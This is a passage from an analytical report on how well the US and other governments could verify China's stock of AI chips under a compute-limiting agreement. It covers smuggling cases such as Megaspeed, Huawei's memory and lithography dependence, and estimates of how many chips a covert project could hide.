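### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that was spun off from a Chinese gaming business. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, which leaves about 50,000, or 37% of the total, unaccounted for.

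As with Iraq's growth medium, the subtraction does not show where the missing items went. The chips could be in China, in a warehouse, or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI's model allows for any number from zero to 50,000 having reached China.

The American inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the next month, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). American officials and Singaporean police also inspected Megaspeed in person that June, CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports. So Nvidia had useful records and could act on them quickly, but by then it had already sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of chips.

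The government acted more slowly than Nvidia. In October 2025, Senator Cotton's office (2025) published a letter describing Megaspeed as a case of diversion through shell companies. BIS did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. President Trump defended the Commerce Secretary's delay, saying the Secretary was being careful not to upset China.

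None of this proves that Megaspeed smuggled chips. BIS said only that there was a significant risk of the company "being or becoming involved in" diversion. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A full count could settle the question of the missing 50,000 chips, though it would be more convincing if an independent body chose the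 firm.

The case also raised doubts about Nvidia's independence. Its chief executive lost his job for less than two weeks in November 2026 over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. A supplier's records are less reassuring if its managers have reasons to protect a customer.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Smugglers can also deceive a supplier before a chip is finished. Huawei has been on an American blacklist since 2019, and tighter rules in 2020 were meant to stop TSMC from making its advanced chips. Huawei got around them by ordering through shell companies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that, according to government officials, TSMC made more than 2 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) for Huawei's Ascend 910B, and Huawei now has all of them. An unnamed Taiwanese official also acknowledged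 to the New York Times that Huawei ended up with the chips. No court has tested the 2 million figure.

Two of these dies make one Ascend 910C. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of the 910Cs survived packaging, so 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 working chips. By ChinaTalk's conversion, that is nearly 580,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, which does not include the 910Cs.

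Of the three cases, this is the most worrying for supplier-side verification. TSMC knew exactly how many dies it had printed, but it did not know, or did not find out in time, who the customer was. It alerted the American government to a possible violation in October 2024, but by then the dies had left Taiwan.

The US responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Rule, which presumes that an advanced chip is restricted unless its designer is on an approved list or the fab can show otherwise. CSIS thought this would probably make the shell-company method impossible. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways a fab or packaging firm can overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An approved list is better for verification than a blacklist because a new shell company starts without permission to buy.

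### China's computing by source

ChinaTalk tried to count all the AI computing available to China, whether inside the country or rented abroad.

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Domestic | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
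| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

Suppliers' records track open sales well. Estimates of legal imports fall in a narrow range because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls began.

ChinaTalk's range for China's domestic chips is much narrower than its range for smuggled ones, even though theory suggests that foreigners should know least about chips that a closed state makes for itself. ChinaTalk explains that Chinese chip companies publish figures in their reports, and that several plan to sell shares and will have to publish more. Much of the remaining uncertainty about domestic chips is about how fast they are.

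This openness might not last under an agreement. Chinese chip companies currently want investors and customers to know how much they sell, and the government likes to show that export controls are failing. A cap on computing would give the government a reason to hide output. The government could buy chips through a secret budget, or tell a company to leave a production line out of its accounts. Smugglers already have reasons to hide their chips, so the sevenfold range for smuggled chips may better indicate how uncertain the domestic count would become.

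The published figures also cover less than they seem to. For Huawei's chips, which make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk used Epoch AI data that rely on outside analysts. Many of these chips may not be fully domestic. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together contain 1.9 million dies. The dies TSMC reportedly made could account for most of these, although SMIC also made Ascend dies.

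A companion ChinaTalk article by Nick Corvino estimated the total from the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their known models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This method is a useful check on today's total, but it would miss a covert project because nobody outside the project would know about its model.

### Computing that China rents abroad

Rented computing is the largest source in ChinaTalk's count and the easiest for suppliers' governments to inspect. The chips are outside China, often in Southeast Asia, so inspectors do not need the Chinese government's permission to visit. The cloud company knows who pays and how many chips each customer uses. If it refuses to share this information, the US government can stop it from buying more chips.

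The range for rented computing is still wide because governments have not required companies to report it. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. The biggest unknown was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A reporting rule could resolve much of this uncertainty within months, while no one can promise such quick progress on smuggled chips.

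Washington has begun to close the gap. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a think tank that favours strict controls, argues that American firms may have been making such sales for over a year. In November, BIS began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to firms with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. There is an exception for American-owned customers, with a reporting requirement.

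These rules could still miss a Chinese customer that rents through a shell company. The cloud company may also be the suspect itself, as in the Megaspeed case. But a shell company that rents 100,000 chips for months runs up a large bill and keeps a data centre busy in a country where investigators can ask questions.

It seems Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same data centre, so the developer's distance from them should matter little. Inspecting rented computing would therefore be important for enforcing a cap.

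### How much better a serious regime could do

Suppliers had little reason to look hard for smuggling because they earned money on every sale, including sales to smugglers, and had only a weak duty to track chips after delivery. In 2025, CNAS proposed that BIS start requiring a notice whenever someone re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. It also noted that chip companies lack the defence industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods.

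In one smuggling case, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. Epoch AI counts all of the chips as smuggled. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the site, but their purpose, according to a press account quoted by Epoch AI, was to make sure the expensive equipment was properly installed. In June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia to question the accuracy of its public statements about diversion, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

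The government had not invested much in enforcement either. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls of every kind. Because suppliers and the government both made so little effort, the loss of about 3% of the world's AI computing is a poor measure of how well suppliers could track chips. A treaty would give suppliers clearer duties and governments a stronger reason to pay for inspectors.

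However, a government would also be a stronger opponent than the smugglers in these cases, who were mostly brokers and small firms that disguised shipments as tea or toys. It could pay more, wait longer and use its intelligence services. Even a large improvement in enforcement might not be enough. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone. If a new regime stopped 90% of that flow, 48,000 a year would still get through, enough for a cluster of 100,000 in just over two years.

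Better tracking would also do little about the chips that smugglers have already delivered. These count towards the unaccounted stock (U), and a cautious verifier would have to start with the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million. Many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, since Chinese companies bought them to run their businesses. China could declare those chips when an agreement began, and the United States could encourage this by promising not to punish the owners. Each declared chip whose serial number matched a supplier's records would reduce the uncertainty by one, but this would depend on China choosing to declare them.

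## What production data show about China's remaining dependence

Even if smuggling stopped, China would have a large supply of AI chips that Nvidia has no record of. Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number.

These chips are weak, and together they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia this year. But that would still be enough for almost nine hidden clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Foreign suppliers' records cover at most the memory, machines and materials used to make the chips, and they become less useful as China makes more of these inputs itself.

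### Huawei's chips and the memory inside them

Memory currently limits how many chips Huawei can make, so Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up its likely sources of memory.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
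| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls this mix uncertain, and the estimate of smuggled memory is the least certain part. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung memory of selling to China. Epoch AI counted unusual jumps in their monthly revenue as smuggling, then estimated the amount of memory by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte.

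Outsiders also have to infer who made the memory in the 950 series. Huawei uses its own brand name, HiZQ 2.0, for the 950DT's memory, which does not identify the manufacturer. For the 950PR, Epoch AI relies partly on a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, produces enough of a slower type of memory to supply that chip.

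Teardowns are better evidence than sales figures of what Chinese factories can make. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei's sales figures for that year therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make.

CXMT is now expanding its own HBM production quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the company to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts CXMT three to four years behind the world leaders. CXMT's stacks probably also have fewer layers. Epoch AI assumes that this year's 950DTs have 96 gigabytes of memory rather than the full 144, because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

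Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. A much rougher calculation, with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, gives 12 to 18 million in 2030. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would use more than a tenth of the 2028 output, and Huawei's customers would probably notice the shortage. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that they already want more chips than Huawei can make. In 2030 the same cluster would use less than 1% of output and would be much easier to miss.

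Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. It presented an accelerated version of this roadmap in September (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The roadmap is only a plan, though, and designing chips sooner doesn't give Huawei more memory to put in them.

### SMIC's process and yield

Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres (nm), and a lower number means more tightly packed transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, is in the 7 nm class and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to improve on N+3's density by only about 20%, and SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

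Yield, the share of dies that work, is harder for outsiders to learn. Epoch AI offers only a hypothetical example, in which 70% of the small dies in Huawei's phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 12% of dies the size of Nvidia's would work. Huawei probably had this problem in mind when it moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. At that defect density, about 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. A verifier who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had processed could therefore still misjudge the number of chips by a factor of two or more.

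### Lithography machines, parts and repairs

SMIC's advanced chips depend on imported machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML and stockpiled before restrictions took effect. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

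This year China began making its own immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names the producer as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company. According to press reports, the company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships around 130 a year.

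Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that the Chinese machine can reach 7 nm by printing a layer in several passes, as SMIC already does on ASML's machines. But nobody has shown the machine in public or published its speed, and this year's deliveries are for testing. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines is far from making ones that run reliably through thousands of wafers. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and delays in supplying them have kept this year's output low.

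Market share can be a misleading measure of China's progress. Chinese toolmakers won 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, but only 18% in lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging. Tom's Hardware ranks Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, fifth in the world by sales, ahead of KLA, although TechInsights still has KLA in its top five. Neither ranking shows whether a 7 nm fab could run without foreign tools. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). However, Chinese fabs still use the machines they bought earlier.

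Those machines need repairs and spare parts, which could help verification. An ASML engineer who services a machine can see that it is still there and roughly how heavily the fab has used it. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban servicing at SMIC, CXMT and several other Chinese firms. This would reduce their output but also end the visits. Chinese fabs have already prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market, where ASML has no record of the sales.

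ASML may not always know who has its machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, finds that Chinese companies disguise their identity to get around restrictions on particular buyers.

China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team had completed it early that year, using parts from older ASML machines. According to the report, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic (TrendForce, 2025).

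Chinese EUV light sources are still much weaker than ASML's, and a machine with a weaker source prints wafers more slowly. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, while a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt source in October 2026. Langdao says that 90% of the source's components are Chinese and that it will be ready for commercial use in three to five years. The remaining 10% could include the parts that are hardest to replace.

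Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes South Korean specialists who suspect that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled an earlier Chinese claim about a DUV machine that, as far as Ahn knew, had never reached mass production.

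### A maximum number of chips from memory

Epoch AI's figures for China's HBM stockpile show how high the ceiling on domestic output (memory stacks obtained, divided by stacks per chip) could be:

1. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect around the start of 2025. Each stack held 16 gigabytes.
2. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so it needs eight stacks.
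3. 13,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1,625,000 chips at most.

Packaging also ruins some chips along with their memory. If a fifth of them fail, as Epoch AI assumes, the maximum falls to 1.3 million.

By Epoch AI's count, Huawei used enough memory in late 2024 and 2025 to make about 300,000 of the older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Assuming that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, Epoch AI subtracts the memory used in these known chips and concludes that Huawei had enough left at the start of 2026 for another 280,000 910Cs.

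That is a best guess, and a verifier would need a maximum. The verifier couldn't rule out that Huawei, or a secret buyer, had the whole stockpile and that packaging wasted almost none of it. The known chips would then have used only 6.1 million stacks, and the remaining 6.9 million would be enough for 865,000 910Cs, or more than 650,000 H100-equivalents. So the maximum is about three times the best guess, not counting any smuggled memory.

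Better records could narrow the gap. Epoch AI had to estimate the size of the stockpile, but Samsung and SK Hynix know how many memory stacks they sold and to whom. However, only Chinese firms know how much memory was lost during packaging.

Huawei can also weaken the limit by changing its designs. The same 13 million stacks could have gone into 3.25 million 910Bs, which need only four each. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably contain no HBM, so a count of HBM would miss them. Huawei designed these chips, the 950PRs, for the first stage of answering a prompt, where slow memory matters less, but they still count towards a cap measured in H100-equivalents.

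Chinese HBM is a bigger problem for a verifier, who would have to estimate CXMT's output from the size of its factories and again guess the yield.

### Why lithography gives a looser maximum

The same method works for lithography machines, with more steps:

Chips per machine per year ≤ (exposures per hour × hours per year ÷ exposures per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

ASML's flagship immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour, so it could make about 2.9 million exposures a year if it ran without a break. If each finished wafer needed 50 exposures, an illustrative figure, the machine could complete about 58,000 wafers a year. A standard wafer fits about 140 of the 400-square-millimetre dies used in Huawei's Ascend 950. At a yield of 35%, about 49 would work, enough for 24 two-die chips. One machine could therefore support about 1.4 million chips a year, nearly all of Huawei's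 expected output for 2026.

Real machines stop for maintenance, and older ones are slower. But even a machine with a tenth of this output would support about 140,000 chips a year, or 70,000 H100-equivalents. China has well over a hundred DUV machines, most of them used to make chips for phones, cars and other products, so a maximum calculated for the whole fleet would be too high to be useful. A useful estimate would require monitoring what each fab prints.

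Machines bought years ago still count towards this maximum, and Chinese-made ones raise it further. Missing even one of the 20 planned for 2027 could matter if they work well.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that fabs spread on wafers before each exposure, may be easier to count. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the main types of DUV machine. Fabs use it up continuously, and it doesn't keep for long, so stockpiling is difficult. In this respect it resembles Iraq's growth medium. But photoresist sales would show only roughly how many exposures Chinese fabs had made, and wouldn't show how many were for AI chips, because phone chips use the same coating.

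### Four stages of maturity

China's dependence on foreign suppliers can be divided into four stages, which overlap because Huawei makes chips with parts from several stages in the same year.

| Stage | What foreign suppliers can still see | What they can no longer see | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese designs made abroad | The number of dies and memory stacks | Where the finished chips go, and the real buyer behind a shell company | Largely over for Huawei, though many 910Cs contain TSMC dies |
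| Chinese fabs with foreign tools and memory | Memory sales, machines, repairs and materials | Wafers processed, yield and finished chips | Ending, with foreign HBM in about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips |
| Domestic HBM | Machines, repairs and materials | The number of memory stacks | Beginning, with about 240,000 chips in 2026 |
| Domestic lithography | Some parts and materials | The number of machines and how hard they run | Five DUV machines planned for 2026, and an EUV prototype that has made no chips |

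For verification, China's move to domestic HBM probably matters more than the last stage, although most public discussion is about that stage, especially EUV. HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, while lithography machines are used to make every kind of chip. Once China makes its own HBM, foreign suppliers will therefore lose their most useful count for tracking its AI chips, even though China will still depend on them for its best chipmaking machines.

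Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's HBM will come from Chinese factories or smugglers, and foreign manufacturers' records will not accurately show either supply.

Suppliers of other tools would still learn something in the third stage. Besi, which makes machines that bond dies on top of one another, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. A foreign official could reasonably conclude from this that Chinese firms were investing heavily in stacking chips, but could not tell how many they had stacked.

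### When the later stages might arrive

Forecasts for domestic lithography differ by a decade.

| Forecast | Domestic immersion DUV | Domestic EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm chipmaking by the mid-2030s | Large-scale chipmaking by the late 2030s |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
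| Chinese government target, reported by Reuters | None reported | Working chips by 2028 |

The AI Futures Project based its forecast on ASML's history. It first measured how long the global industry took to get from early development to commercial production, which was 27 to 30 years for 7 nm chips made with DUV and 23 years for EUV. Adding these periods to possible starting dates for China's efforts gave 2032 to 2038 for DUV and 2038 to 2044 for EUV. It then matched China's current machines to old ASML models and assumed China would progress from there at ASML's pace, which gave 2033 to 2036 for DUV and 2037 to 2039 for EUV.

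In a similar comparison, UBS placed China about where ASML stood in 2004, roughly 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV machines. UBS was more optimistic about DUV, partly because of a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and lasers.

UBS also predicted a different milestone, which was when China could produce DUV machines in volume, while the AI Futures Project predicted when fabs would use those machines to make 7 nm chips on a large scale. The AI Futures Project's forecast came a month before the news about Aishengna, but that news concerned five untested machines and doesn't contradict it.

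China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before settling on tin, a step China can skip. China has also hired former ASML employees and bought second-hand parts, and its government is putting a lot of money into the work. AI could help with software and simulations, although engineers would still need to run physical experiments.

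But ASML worked closely with TSMC and had suppliers, such as Zeiss, that were already the best in the world. Chinese suppliers have less experience, and Chinese fabs have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists Chinese government targets of domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the first target and, by most forecasts, will miss the second.

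The late dates for EUV seem more plausible than the early ones, at least for commercial production. But the evidence is mostly the history of one company, ASML, which was inventing the technology rather than copying it.

A covert project also doesn't need commercial production. At the yield assumed above, 100,000 Ascend 950s would take only about 4,000 wafers. A for-profit company wouldn't run a slow machine that ruined most of its wafers, but a government might. A verifier should therefore worry about domestic lithography some years before the dates in these forecasts.

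The forecasts for total output are closer together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that China will not be able to produce as much computing power in a year as three million Nvidia H200s provide until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This roughly fits Epoch AI's figures of about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and, on optimistic assumptions, 12 million or more in 2030.

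### Large numbers of weaker chips

Developers train large models by spreading the calculations over thousands of chips, so two slow chips can in principle replace one that is twice as fast. The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of the 950DT version at one site, which would equal about 80,000 H100s.

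In practice, two slow chips do less than one fast one because they spend more time exchanging data. Huawei tries to compensate with very large systems. This year it plans to ship a system that links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI says Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well these systems work.

Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. More recent claims are more favourable. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training, the later phase that refines a model. The Shenzhen government announced that result. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines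 the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

Even if these claims are exaggerated, developers who can't get Western chips can train on weaker Chinese ones at extra cost, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A government running a covert project would probably accept that cost.

The clearest outside measurement of Chinese chips in use comes from Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the servers could use. Four buildings had dense cooling. Water vapour above a cooling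 tower and coloured blurs on moving fans helped show that three of them were operating.

Cottier and Bye estimated that these three buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The 90% range is wide, at 36,000 to 141,000, and the images can't show which chips are inside. They inferred the chip types from estimates of what Huawei had sold by the time each building opened, so their result is not an independent check on Huawei's sales.

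Horinger had about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which leaves about 800,000 elsewhere. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They were not trying to account for every chip, and many are probably in smaller commercial data centres. But anyone looking for a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would have to search among a very large number whose locations are unknown.

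Weaker chips make a hidden site larger and hotter. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the operating servers at 170 megawatts before cooling, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An Nvidia B200 would draw roughly 2 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents | Chips needed | Approximate power |
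|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 130,000 | 210 megawatts, before cooling |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 80 megawatts, including cooling |

Newer Huawei chips may not reduce the difference. Epoch AI's projection for the next building at Horinger, which will use Ascend 950s, implies more than 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

As China replaces smuggled Nvidia chips with its own, foreign suppliers will know less about its chips, but analysts will have more to look for in satellite images. How much that helps depends on whether they know where to look. Horinger was easy to find because construction there began with an official ceremony. A covert project inside one of the aluminium smelters Harithas discusses would be much harder to spot.

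## What models of hidden projects say about how many chips could escape

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly, and superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the plan.

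A covert project could use the other 1.5%, which might be 27,000 or 300,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which total the percentage refers to. Neither figure includes chips that China makes after the agreement begins.

### How Plan A accounts for 98.5% of chips

Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit. According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces; the governments would trace the rest through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare.

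Supplier-side verification, the second step, works best for chips that an honest foreign company sold to an honest customer. Nvidia's records show which company bought a server, but that company may be a smuggler's front, and Huawei's records are in China.

Public data fall far short of 98.5%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest data centres covers buildings with 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could name the owner, though not always the location, of 15.7 million chips, or 78%. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Governments have spies, better satellites and the power to demand records, so they should do much better than a research group. But to reach 98.5% they would need most owners in both countries to declare their chips truthfully.

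Astral Codex Ten first applies the 98.5% to all existing chips and then to China's chips alone. The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of that is 300,000. China has about 1.8 million inside its borders, going by ChinaTalk's median estimates, and 1.5% of that is 27,000. If all 300,000 were hidden in China, inspectors would have missed a sixth of the country's chips.

The plan's supplement on covert projects supports the larger number. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the world has far more chips by the time the deal begins in the scenario. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000, compared with roughly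 200 million in the world.

The range assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The team behind the plan says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about them. But the median leaves out the chance that someone discovers the project after it starts running, and the team thinks inspectors or spies would very likely find a project with about 500,000 chips. The team is more confident about 2040, because it expects lie detectors and new ways of checking AI use without exposing secrets to have ruled out a covert project by then.

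### Searching for buildings

In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and give several reasons not to depend on finding hidden data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and several such sites could work on one model. The world already had about 500 data centres of more than 10 megawatts, and over 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to purposes other than AI. A government could also generate the power itself, since a naval reactor can produce tens of megawatts or more. The amount of computing AI chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a cluster built a year and a half later needs half the electricity for the same capacity.

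Inspecting every large data centre would also be intrusive, because some run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered, but they would still trust it less than chip tracking.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, worked out the smallest data centre that an outside observer can recognise. The best clue is the cooling equipment.

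| Computing at the site, in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But none of the data centres in the sample were deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if a government conceals them, although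 hiding 100,000 in one place would be difficult.

These sizes assume Nvidia chips. Huawei's chips at Horinger use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, so a site using them would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. A covert project that had to use Chinese chips would therefore be somewhat easier to see.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of verification do. They think inspectors could keep new chips under control for some years, because so few companies make them. In the worst case, governments could halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track. This is convincing for TSMC, but only the Chinese government could order SMIC to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which is the main difficulty when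 one of them is a closed state.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, proposes a draft treaty with the same gap. Intelligence agencies would search for existing chips together with each country's own police, including China's, using sales records, compulsory reports, power data, inspections and whistleblowers.

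Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They say each of their six verification methods could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it, so a failure in one would not ruin the system. The three that monitor chips still need a lot of research, and until then a cheat could probably get around them. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. If an agreement began soon, finding a hidden site in China would depend mostly on people who know about it.

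### Running the numbers

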